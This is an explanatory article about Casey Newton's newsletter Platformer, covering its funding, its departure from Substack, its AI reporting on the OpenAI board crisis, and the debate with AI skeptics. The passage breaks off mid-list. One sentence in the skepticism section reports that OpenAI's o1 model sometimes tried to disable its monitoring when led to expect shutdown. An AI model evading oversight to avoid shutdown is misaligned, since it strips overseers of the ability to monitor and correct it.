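# Platformer: Casey Newton's newsletter and its coverage of AI companies

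## How Platformer began, how it is funded and what it covers

Platformer is an independent technology newsletter that the journalist Casey Newton founded in October 2020, after seven years at the technology news site The Verge. It is published by email and on the web, and is funded by paid subscriptions and some advertising. Newton started it to cover social networks and their effects on democracy. Its About page now lists artificial intelligence as its first subject, followed by the politics of technology (content moderation, regulation, antitrust, privacy, speech) and the changing industry around both. Its columns up to late September 2026 reflect that list, covering OpenAI's agents for business, the model GPT-6 Astra, the sudden public interest in existential risk, Meta's virtual-reality glasses and an antitrust ruling.

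Until April 2026, Newton wrote three columns a week. He explained in Platformer that he gave up that schedule because AI had begun to do parts of the job. An automated briefing he had built for himself found stories overnight about as well as he did, and he expected executives and policy staff to turn to chatbots for news analysis before long. He dropped the long list of links at the end of each column, which the aggregator Techmeme did better, to spend the time on original reporting. Free subscribers still get at least one column a week. Paying subscribers get another on Thursdays, written as a reporter's notebook, and further stories when Newton has news to report.

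The masthead lists three people: Newton, founder and editor; Lindsey Choo, who handles links; and Ella Markianos, a fellow whose post the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports. The latest dated subscriber figures are from September 2025, when Newton wrote in Platformer that the newsletter had 200,000 free subscribers and "thousands" of paying ones. He also wrote that it had sold all its advertising to the end of the year and that the business had so far paid for five jobs, one of them part-time. Paid subscriptions are presumably the main source of income, but "thousands" is too imprecise to show how much they bring in. The price has been $100 a year since 2020, so 2,000 subscribers would bring in $200,000 and 8,000 would bring in $800,000.

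### From The Verge to Substack

Newton began writing a daily newsletter, The Interface, at The Verge in 2017. He wrote on an older version of Platformer's About page that, in the same year, foreign manipulation of Facebook and Twitter persuaded him to stop covering platforms mainly as businesses and to treat them as "quasi-states". His best-known work of the period was a year-long series in 2019 about Facebook's content moderators, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder from reviewing posts that may break Facebook's rules. Newton recounted in Platformer's launch announcement that one of Facebook's biggest moderation vendors then quit the business, and Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement with its moderators. According to the current About page, the reporting "helped lead to" the settlement, which also depended on plaintiffs and lawyers.

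Newton announced Platformer in September 2020 and began publishing on 5 October. One edition a week was free, and subscribers paid $10 a month or $100 a year to get four. He said he left a secure job during a pandemic because layoffs were gutting journalism and he wanted to show that readers could support reporters directly. He also thought he might see the big platforms more clearly if his publication did not depend on them for traffic or advertising. Substack, which hosts newsletters and collects subscription payments for their writers, supplied the software in return for 10 percent of revenue. Newton turned down the cash advance that Substack offered some writers but accepted a healthcare stipend.

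About 24,000 people followed Newton from The Interface. He had expected 10 percent of them to pay, but closer to 5 percent did, or roughly 1,200 people. In *What I learned from a year on Substack*, Newton (2021) wrote that a Substack grew only through tweets, a claim he called "85% serious". In *What I learned in my second year on Substack*, Newton (2022) compared the new subscriptions that followed a good story to getting a raise on the day of publication.

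That model had its best year after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Zoë Schiffer, a former Verge reporter, had joined as managing editor, and she and Newton used sources inside the company to report on the turmoil. Free subscriptions rose from just under 75,000 to about 155,000 in the year to September 2023, according to Platformer. Schiffer, Newton and The Verge's Alex Heath wrote a *New York* magazine cover story on the takeover, and Schiffer wrote a book about it, *Extremely Hardcore* (2024), before leaving for *Wired* later that year. The reporting probably wasn't the only cause of the subscriber growth, since Newton later attributed some of it to Substack's promotional tools and called it less durable than what came after.

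### The dispute over Nazi newsletters

Trust and safety is the work of writing and enforcing an online platform's rules against abuse, fraud and harmful content. It involves deciding what a rule forbids and whether to look for violations or wait for complaints. Substack's founders and many of its writers clashed over both questions in the winter of 2023–24, and Platformer reported on the dispute and took part in it.

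In November 2023, Jonathan M. Katz reported in *The Atlantic* that at least 16 Substack newsletters displayed overt Nazi symbols and that dozens more promoted far-right extremism. Platformer's *Substack says it will remove Nazi publications from the platform*, published on 8 January 2024, recounts the reaction. In December, 247 Substack writers signed an open letter asking the company to clarify its policy. Substack co-founder Hamish McKenzie replied that he and his colleagues did not like Nazis either, but that censoring them or cutting off their income would make the problem worse. More than 100 other writers, including Bari Weiss and Richard Dawkins, urged the company not to intervene. Substack's published rules already banned incitement to violence against protected groups, but it was unclear how broadly the company would interpret that ban.

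Newton and his colleagues worked with other journalists and researchers on extremism to review dozens of active newsletters that promoted violent ideologies, then picked out the plainest cases. The Deep Dive's *Platformer Leaves Substack Over Stance on Pro-Nazi Content* quotes Newton as counting seven that explicitly supported the German Nazis of the 1930s and called for violence against Jews and others. Substack removed one before the team sent its list and five of the other six afterwards. The company told Platformer that it had reconsidered how it interpreted its existing policy, but would not change the policy's text or proactively search for neo-Nazi material.

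The journalist Jesse Singal, quoted with approval in Hot Air's *Platformer Deplatforms Itself* (2024), objected that Newton had kept two facts from his readers: the search had found only six newsletters worth reporting, and Substack earned nothing from them. Hot Air, a conservative site, put their combined readership at 100, on a platform with 2 million subscribers. The complaint has some merit, since the article of 8 January referred to "several publications" without giving a number, though it did acknowledge that extremist newsletters were a small fraction of the total.

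Newton presented the list as a test of Substack. He had sent the company clear-cut examples "in a spirit of inquiry", as quoted by The Deep Dive, because he needed its answer to judge whether Platformer could stay. The six examples are therefore good evidence of how Substack applied its policy, but neither side can infer much from them about how much extremism it hosted. Newton's broader argument was about Substack's design. The company sent users a weekly digest of posts ranked for them by an algorithm, and it had added a social feed called Notes. Both could bring a fringe writer new readers and income, which made it harder for Substack to present itself as a mere host.

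Newton announced on 11 January that Platformer would move to Ghost, an open-source publishing system. Pixel Envy's *Platformer Is the Latest Newsletter to Leave Substack* pointed out that Platformer was the one in Substack's marketing images, although Substack had bigger newsletters. Newton gave his deciding reason in *Why Platformer is leaving Substack*. Until he published the story of 8 January, he had believed that Substack would publicly commit to removing pro-Nazi material proactively, but he no longer did. Staying would also have looked bad for a writer on this beat. Newton told CNN, in an interview excerpted in Roush's *Newton’s decision to take newsletter off Substack* (2024), that he was always writing about companies "failing to live up to their stated values". Leaving was at least partly in Platformer's business interest, because it had already lost scores of paying customers over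 the issue.

### What the move cost

Eight months later, Platformer (2024) reported that it had 190,196 subscribers, about 35,000 more than a year before, and that its revenue had risen by about 11 percent. Fewer people were signing up to pay by the month, which Newton attributed to having fewer scoops that year and to the ease of paying on Substack, which already has many readers' card details. But churn, the rate at which paying readers cancel, fell from 4.19 to 2.7 percent. Newton put off hiring another reporter while he waited to see the effect on income, and the staff took over customer service.

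Newton said that part of the 11 percent increase came from no longer giving Substack a tenth of revenue. If the figure compares what Platformer kept in two successive years, eight months without the fee would account for roughly seven of the eleven percentage points. A new advertisement in the free weekly edition also brought in nearly $100,000 in its first year, so subscription income may hardly have grown. Newton also had to pay for Ghost's hosting and for the service that sends reminders and welcome emails, though together these cost less than Substack's cut.

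By September 2025, Platformer's free subscriptions had grown by only about 5 percent in a year. Newton blamed himself first, because revenue rose and fell with his scoops and he had found fewer of them. He also acknowledged that Substack's network used to bring in large numbers of readers and that X, formerly Twitter, where he stopped posting in 2024, had been the best place to promote his work. The business kept growing without either, but more slowly.

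Newton's old subject was also shrinking. He wrote that a handful of Meta executives rewrote the company's speech rules in 2025 without consulting its large policy team. He saw this as further evidence that platforms had lost interest in making themselves safer, a decline he traced to Musk's takeover of Twitter. In his view, AI was the one area where technology policy still felt relevant.

### Sources and podcasts

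Newton speaks regularly with company leaders, current and former employees, policymakers and academics. On Platformer's About page, he commits to naming sources whenever possible and to describing the roles of anonymous sources as specifically as he can. Much of the material starts as a tip. In April 2026, Newton described feeling dread when he received a promising tip over Signal, the encrypted messaging app, because verifying it would take many phone calls and perhaps meetings in person, and he had no time for them with three deadlines a week. Tips have also become harder to check now that documents are easy to fake. Newton wrote in Platformer about catching a supposed whistleblower who had tried to support a viral post with AI-generated evidence.

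Newton has also reached people who do not read newsletters through podcasts. He and Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, pitched the podcast Hard Fork to the paper in 2021, expecting to cover attempts to rebuild the internet on cryptocurrency technology. Newton (2026) writes in *What was Hard Fork?* that the show began in the fall of 2022, although Platformer's About page dates his time as co-host from 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after the show began, and AI became its main subject. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were regular guests, along with researchers, teachers, students and doctors.

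Hard Fork ended in September 2026. By then, Newton and Roose had formed their own company, Machine Gods Media, and NPR (2026), the American public radio network, announced that it would distribute their next show, Machine Gods, which started in the third week of October. In *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) promised episodes every Wednesday and Friday, with an emphasis on video. They called their approach "AI realism", meaning that they take both the warnings about AI and its benefits seriously. NPR plans to put the show on its member stations in early 2027. Platformer remains a separate publication and has made its own audio, including a 2026 series on what AI means for jobs and a follow-up that opened with *The man who tried 200 to-do apps has some advice about AI*.

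### Influence and reputation

Platformer's influence shows most plainly when other outlets pick up its stories. Engadget's *Substack removes five pro-Nazi newsletters but says its rules aren’t changing* credits Platformer with reporting the removals first. This is also the clearest case of Platformer's work leading a company to act, because Substack acted on newsletters that Newton's team had sent it. Platformer's effect is harder to establish in other cases. Grammarly, which makes writing software, told Platformer that it would let experts opt out of its "expert review" feature, which had made Newton an unwilling editor. The company later withdrew the feature, but by then it also faced a class-action lawsuit, and nothing on record shows how much the coverage or the suit influenced the decision.

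Platformer has shown that one reporter's subscribers can pay for a small newsroom. Newton said he had learned from Judd Legum, Emily Atkin and other writers who went independent before him. At the launch he promised to spend at least two hours a week advising people who wanted to follow, and Substack built a mentorship program around the offer. Several technology and media newsletters have since done well, including 404 Media, Status and Game File, though Newton takes no credit for the success of the friends and colleagues he advised. Platformer's success may be hard to repeat. Molly White, who writes her own newsletter, welcomed its 2024 results in *On "What I learned in year four of Platformer"* but noted that few newsletters operate on that scale.

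Journalists hold Platformer in high regard, though regard is not the same as influence. When Newton changed his schedule in April 2026, Nieman Lab, which covers the news business for journalists, reported the change, and Roush (2026), in *How one independent tech journalist is competing with AI*, relayed the story to business reporters. Some of the praise comes from people close to Newton. The Verge's *Platformer's Casey Newton on surviving the great media collapse* (2024) presented small newsletters as a bright spot in a failing industry and Newton as having run one very successfully. The interviewer, a former colleague, told the audience that the two were very close friends.

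## Early AI reporting and the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Platformer began turning to AI within a week of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Newton's column *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* opened with the product's failings. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had temporarily banned answers written by the chatbot because many of them were wrong but looked right. Newton then praised what ChatGPT could do, from fixing broken code to drafting sensitive emails, and contrasted it with Google, which answered plenty of questions but did not write emails. The column was commentary based on public posts, a report in The Verge and Newton's own experiments, one of which produced a theme song for Hard Fork.

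### Reports from inside Microsoft and Amazon

Three months later, in March 2023, Schiffer and Newton reported in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The team's job was to turn the company's general principles on AI into rules that product designers could use. It had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganization in October 2022.

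The reporters had a recording of the meeting that followed the reorganization. In it, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that the pressure from Microsoft's top executives to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". He said the team was evolving and not going away. On 6 March, its remaining members learned on a video call that the team was being eliminated.

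Platformer also had a memo in which the team warned about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text. A prompt with just an artist's name and a medium produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists, but employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing so. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

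Microsoft did not dispute the layoffs. It said it had spent six years adding people who worked on responsible AI, both in product teams and in a central office that remained open. The *Fortune* article *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) credited Platformer with the first report and repeated the company's statement. The recording is strong evidence of why Microsoft shrank the team in 2022, because the executive in charge gave the reason himself. It is harder to say whether Microsoft's products became riskier, as the employees thought and the company did not, because the story included no independent measure.

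Schiffer's report on Amazon, *Amazon’s Q has ‘severe hallucinations’ and leaks confidential data in public preview*, published in Platformer at the start of December 2023, also relied on leaked documents. Amazon had announced Q, a chatbot for businesses, three days earlier and promoted it as more secure than consumer chatbots. Schiffer quoted employees who had warned colleagues that Q was making things up and revealing internal discount programs, unreleased features and the location of data centers. One had marked the problem as "sev 2", serious enough to page engineers at night.

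Amazon first said that employees were giving feedback through the usual channels and that it had found no security issue. After publication, it also denied that Q had leaked confidential information, and Platformer added the denial to the story. The documents record what employees reported to one another but do not establish that any customer received secret information. Schiffer noted that some of the risks the documents described were typical of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The OECD's *Amazon's AI Chatbot Q Leaks Confidential Data Due to Hallucinations* (2023), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, is less cautious. It treats the leak as fact and mentions only that Amazon played it down.

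### What readers asked for

Between those two reports, in May 2023, Platformer published *Why I'm having trouble covering AI*, in which Newton compared the views of two pioneers of the field. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google, partly so he could warn about misinformation, job losses and killer robots. Jürgen Schmidhuber thought such fears were misplaced. A reporter who believed Hinton might mention the danger in every story, while one who believed Schmidhuber would mostly write about products. The column gave a better account of this disagreement than the Microsoft report two months earlier, which had stated that everyone involved in developing AI agreed that its risks were possibly existential.

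Newton also remembered that reporters were criticized after the 2016 US election for hyping technology companies and neglecting the consequences of their growth. He did not want to repeat the mistake. He added AI to the core subjects on Platformer's About page, stating that fears of massive disruption "may be justified", and asked readers for advice.

Readers sent Newton dozens of messages, which he sorted into seven principles in Platformer's *How you want me to cover artificial intelligence*. They wanted precise definitions, less hype, more attention to the people who build AI and the people it affects, and judgments about which products would succeed. They also wanted him to explain tradeoffs and to resist the idea that any future is inevitable. The remaining principle was "Predict less, explain more". One reader asked why a technology journalist should settle questions on which experts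 disagree. Newton conceded the point and promised fewer anxious predictions, but he made several in November.

### The firing and the column of 20 November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) safely and for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, above all Microsoft. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary and could fire its chief executive. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI, namely chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

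On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the independent directors fired Altman, and Brockman quit. By Monday the board had hired Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. More than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave unless both men returned, and Sutskever had apologized and changed sides. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back.

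Newton wrote Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* on the Monday after Altman was fired, before the dispute was resolved. He disclosed recent contact with both sides. Altman had suggested a conversation about AI's long-term future, and Newton and Roose had interviewed him for Hard Fork on 15 November, two days before the firing. Less than two months earlier, on stage at a conference, Newton had asked Toner whether she would really stop OpenAI's work if she thought it necessary. She avoided the question, and she declined to comment after the firing. Neither she nor Altman had given him an explanation for it.

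Newton began with the board's failure to explain why it had removed Altman. In its announcement, the board accused him of not being "consistently candid" with directors but gave no examples. Sutskever told employees that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI's technology benefited humanity, which some took to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. Then Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said the cause was a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or any problem with finances, safety or security. Shear also denied that the board had acted over a specific disagreement about safety. Newton thought that these statements together nearly exonerated Altman and that the directors' silence had made him the hero of the story.

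Newton then asked why OpenAI had such a board. Its founders had considered a government project and an ordinary startup, but chose a nonprofit because they did not want a single profit-seeking company to control an AI more capable than people. They later needed investors' money to pay for larger models, but Newton argued that the directors' job was still "explicitly to ignore any concerns about money in favor of safe AI development". He also defended effective altruism, the philanthropic movement in which Toner and McCauley had worked. Its reputation had collapsed with the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter. But its members were early to fund research on AI's long-term dangers, and Newton thought they had been right about the speed of progress.

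Altman was also raising a new investment fund, seeking billions of dollars for a company that would make AI chips, and launching Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency venture that scans people's eyes. Steve Jobs and Jack Dorsey had each worked at two companies at once, but neither had led an organization with a public mission to be cautious. Newton saw an obvious conflict of interest, because a chip company might speed up the technology that OpenAI was supposed to develop carefully. He also raised the question of what Altman had told the board about these ventures.

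Newton did not think any of this excused the directors. He thought they might have found a remedy short of firing Altman, and that they could never have won a fight with such a popular leader. They had also endangered a company that depended on constant new investment. He allowed that people might eventually judge them good stewards of OpenAI's mission, but he thought they had failed entirely as stewards of the institution. He concluded that they "got almost everything wrong" but were right to worry about the terms on which companies build AI.

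Platformer issued a correction on 21 November because Newton had wrongly implied that the founders raised the $1 billion they sought. His argument did not depend on the figure.

### What his sources added

A week later, with Altman back at work, Newton published Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*. He repeated his criticism of the directors and then reported what people close to OpenAI and its board had told him, without naming them:

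- The directors moved as soon as they had a majority, because they expected Altman to use enormous resources to stop them. In their haste they did not plan for the employees' disbelief or for the need to explain themselves.
- Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign. By holding out, the board kept D'Angelo in place, got a say for the departing directors in choosing new ones and secured an independent investigation.
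- The board had talked to Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, about becoming a director before the crisis. It could not agree on any new members. Taylor then joined under the settlement, along with the economist Larry Summers.
- The board never received a letter about Q*, an OpenAI model that could solve basic math problems. Reuters had reported that researchers wrote to the directors to warn them of a discovery that might threaten humanity.
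- Nor did it receive an anonymous letter, which Elon Musk had promoted on X, accusing Altman and Brockman of deceit.

These items made the outcome look less like a total victory for Altman than it had at first. They also came from people with an interest in how readers saw the board, and the item about concessions made the board members look good.

### Two other readings

Newton blamed the directors and, to a lesser extent, Altman, while others blamed nonprofit control. Brian Armstrong, CEO of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, complained of an "AI safety coup" that had destroyed $80 billion of value. Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* quoted the complaint and argued more carefully that OpenAI's structure was unstable. He wrote that nonprofits tend to follow their biggest donors' wishes, and that OpenAI's biggest backer was a software company that expected a return.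 In the Columbia Journalism Review, Mathew Ingram likewise described OpenAI as a company with two masters.

Newton granted that there was something to this view, but replied that if Altman had done one job well, he could have managed the board's concerns and still built a giant company. That seems too optimistic. OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's money whether or not Altman had a chip venture, and Newton himself wrote that ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought to employees. Both facts suggest a clash was likely even under a more attentive chief executive.

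Max Read thought the story was funny and revealing but not important, because OpenAI had never made a profit, other companies were working on similar technology, and its power to transform the economy was unproven. Newton thought the stakes were what OpenAI would build and who would decide how to release it. Read's doubts were reasonable in 2023 but have held up poorly. By May 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

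### Why the board acted

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. According to OpenAI, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of people and found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The Daily Journal reported that Taylor, by then the board's chair, told reporters the old board had acted in good faith. In a statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight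 should be unacceptable".

Witnesses gave more accounts of Altman's removal in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit purpose. Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, until departures left a board whose majority was not "obviously friendly" to him. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* also covers a 52-page memo he wrote at the independent directors' request, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Toner testified by video that there was no single cause, and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI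 Chat With Musk*. Altman denied being dishonest when he took the stand.

The trial did not settle any of this. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the jury rejected the suit on 18 May 2026 because Musk had filed it too late, without ruling on its merits.

Later evidence supports Newton's complaint that the board explained itself badly, but it also suggests that he need not have looked beyond the reason it gave. WilmerHale concluded that the board's brief announcement had stated its reasons accurately. The directors fired Altman because they thought he was not candid with them, and they had a long, unpublished memo saying so. Neither of Newton's columns mentions it. The memo had weaknesses that might have made it hard to defend. Sutskever got most or all of its screenshots from Murati and did not check her account with the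 other people it named. He testified that he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Newton's emphasis on safety and money therefore describes the board's purpose well but does not reliably explain why it acted. The conflict of interest he saw in Altman's outside ventures justified questions, but no one has confirmed that it led to the firing. OpenAI's summary does not mention the ventures, although the company strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy at the same time.

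### The sourced claims and the forecasts

Newton's reporting on the board's haste has held up best. WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened schedule, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and did not expect to destabilize the company. Sutskever also called the process rushed. He blamed the board's inexperience, whereas Newton's sources had blamed fear of Altman. But Sutskever also testified that he hid the memo from Altman because Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". His criticism of the board deserves some caution because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

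D'Angelo stayed on the board and the investigation took place, which confirms two of the concessions. The settlement also kept Altman off the board, but he regained his seat in March 2024. Newton's accounts of the departing directors' say in choosing new ones, the earlier talks with Taylor and the two letters still depend on anonymous sources. The finding that safety did not drive the decision is consistent with Newton's denial about Q*, but it does not establish what researchers wrote or sent.

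Newton's charge that the directors failed the institution is harder to test, because it depends on what they owed it. If their job was to ignore money, harming the company was a failure only to the extent that the mission needed the company. Newton assumed that it did, and feared that Microsoft would otherwise build the same technology for profit. Toner appears to have disagreed. Sutskever recalled executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that this would be consistent with the mission. He also testified that Anthropic's leaders and the board briefly discussed a merger that weekend that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, and that Toner seemed the most supportive director. Sutskever opposed it, and the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. If his memory is right, at least one director was considering ways to pursue the mission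 without OpenAI in its existing form, a possibility Newton did not discuss in his columns.

Newton's predictions were less accurate than his reporting. On 20 November, he found it "extremely difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could raise the money it needed. Altman's return a day later removed the main obstacle, and investors kept funding the company. Newton was more accurate on 27 November, when he expected the departing directors to speak eventually and thought the story might have another twist.

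Newton also predicted that it would be a long time before anyone in the industry again tried anything but the path of least resistance. OpenAI's history only partly supports this. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that seeks profit but also has a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had secured a condition that its directors consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. That is close to the duty he described in 2023, though it applies only to safety and security. The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can delay the release of models. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice.

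Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, doubts that this oversight is strong enough, especially after the company's safety incidents in 2026. It found no public evidence that the safety committee had its own staff. The nonprofit's board has the power to remove the corporation's directors, but as of September 2026, every member of that board except Kolter was also a director of the corporation.

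## Newton's argument that AI is real and dangerous, and the skeptics' replies

In late November 2024, Newton attended the Curve, a conference in Berkeley where engineers, safety researchers, academics and former government staff discussed AI's biggest risks. He came away thinking that critics who build or study AI had little in common with critics who post about it on social networks and in newsletters. In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer on 5 December, he associated the outside critics with the view that AI "is fake and sucks". Those who build or study AI thought it was "real and dangerous", and Newton agreed with them.

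Newton used "AI" to mean generative AI such as ChatGPT, and "real" to mean a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry. He pointed out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure the following year. He thought investors were usually right, though they sometimes misjudge a whole sector, as they had with crypto. He found everyday uses more persuasive and listed ten from 2024. For example, an Australian bank had halved its customers' losses from scams, and a patient with the nerve disease ALS had regained a lost voice.

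His evidence that AI is dangerous was weaker. Amazon's security chief had said that attempts to break into its systems rose from 100 million to 750 million a day within about seven months, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the rise was due to AI. In OpenAI's tests of its model o1, the model sometimes tried to switch off its monitoring when it was led to expect a shutdown. Newton acknowledged that OpenAI had let the model misbehave freely. He accused skeptics of focusing on what AI does badly, such as counting the r's in "strawberry", while engineers improved what it does best. He wanted skeptics to plan for continued progress.

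Newton wrote that no one knew whether the models then in development would reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Mind Matters, a technology news site, wrongly reported that he insisted superintelligence was coming soon.

The skeptics disagreed with Newton about what AI models can do, whether selling them will be profitable, and whether critics can fairly be divided into two camps. Events since 2024 have supported Newton most clearly on the first point.

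### What the models can do

Newton's main example of a skeptic was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. Marcus had published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, got wrong, but GPT-4 later answered them correctly. According to an explanation Newton borrowed from the blogger Scott Alexander, skeptics declare that a task requires true intelligence, a bigger model then does it, and the skeptics find another task.

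Marcus's *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* replied that fixing an example does not fix the type of error it illustrates. Companies can train a model on a published prompt, but the model may still fail on a slight variation. In 2020, Marcus and Ernest Davis had found GPT-3 weak at reasoning about causes, physical objects, psychology and mathematics. Four years later, Marcus thought no model had robustly overcome any of those weaknesses. In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he accepted that progress had been fast until 2022 but argued that the gains had since shrunk. The heads of Microsoft and Google had both said AI would probably need new breakthroughs.

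The point about published examples was a good one, because a model can pass a public test if it has seen the answers. But it can't have seen the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct.

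Memorized answers cannot explain those proofs, and Marcus was wrong to expect a slowdown. His narrower claim, that more data and computing power would not be enough on their own, has held up better. He had told Newton by email that if generative AI improved, something else would probably be the reason. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) calculated that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws suggested that the decline would slow. The faster improvement probably means that OpenAI found better methods as well as building bigger models.

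Greater capability has not made chatbots dependable either. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections, in which 14 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated.

David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, gave the best reason to keep paying attention to AI's failures. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he distinguished technology that works as intended but has unexpected results at scale from technology that institutions come to depend on despite its unresolved flaws. His example of flawed technology was ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire by sound. In 2012, *The New York Times* covered the system as a possible threat to privacy. In 2024, it reported on an audit that found the system wasted police officers' time. Karpf blamed governments for believing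 the marketing and journalists for being too credulous. His argument still holds despite the progress since 2024, because a model that can prove a famous conjecture may still be a bad substitute for a radiologist.

### Whether the business pays

Edward Ongweso Jr., who writes the newsletter The Tech Bubble, thought that Newton's figures for users and investment explained very little. Ongweso (2024) wrote in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* that the two-camp scheme "overlooks financials, harms, impacts, political economy". User counts do not show why employers adopt chatbots, what the $250 billion is buying or how a product fits into its maker's business model. Marcus added that OpenAI did not expect to make a profit before 2029. Karpf doubted that $20-a-month subscriptions could repay the investment and thought the return would have to come from disrupting whole industries,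 such as health care and law.

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, doubted much more. In Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, he said that no one could rely on a model to do the same thing twice. When the interviewer mentioned the billions corporations were spending on AI licenses, Zitron asked where the number came from. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's objection that he doubts AI's usefulness, revenue, adoption and data center construction all at once, and so cannot tell which doubts are plausible. His forecasts have also fared badly. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron described the major technology companies as dying.

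Customers have since shown that they will pay for AI. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that more cash was going out than coming in. Investors became nervous that autumn, and chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. But *Fortune* reported that on 4 December, Anthropic's shares were about 45 percent above their public offering price of two weeks earlier. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so neither movement shows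 whether the spending will be profitable.

By the spring of 2026, Newton was asking what kind of bubble AI was. The subtitle of Platformer's *We may now know what kind of AI bubble this is* begins "Think railroads, not crypto". Many railroad investors lost their money, but the lines stayed in use for generations. The comparison fits the evidence better than Newton's 2024 definition, under which a technology was "real" only if it could support a profitable industry. AI has proved useful and in demand, but it is still unclear whether the companies paying for it will get their money back.

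### Whether two camps describe the critics

Newton wrote that he had come to associate Marcus with the belief that superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and that language models would fade as NFTs, the digital collectibles of the crypto boom, had. Later in the same essay, he reported that Marcus expected powerful AI and did not exactly say that AI is fake and sucks. Marcus was angry because he had told Newton this by email before publication.

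Marcus also objected that an AI can be both overrated and dangerous, since a system that cannot tell truth from falsehood is still useful to a propagandist. He listed deepfakes and discrimination in employment, insurance and housing among the harms already happening, and said that skeptics tend to document such risks rather than offer comfort. He and Newton wanted much the same policies, including a dedicated AI regulator. Marcus thought that even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong that progress was slowing justified immediate preparation.

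Benjamin Riley, an educator and a friend of Marcus, tried to describe the skeptics properly in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. He named eight groups and gave Marcus an entry of his own because he fits several of them. They include:

- cognitive scientists who doubt that bigger language models will reason as people do;
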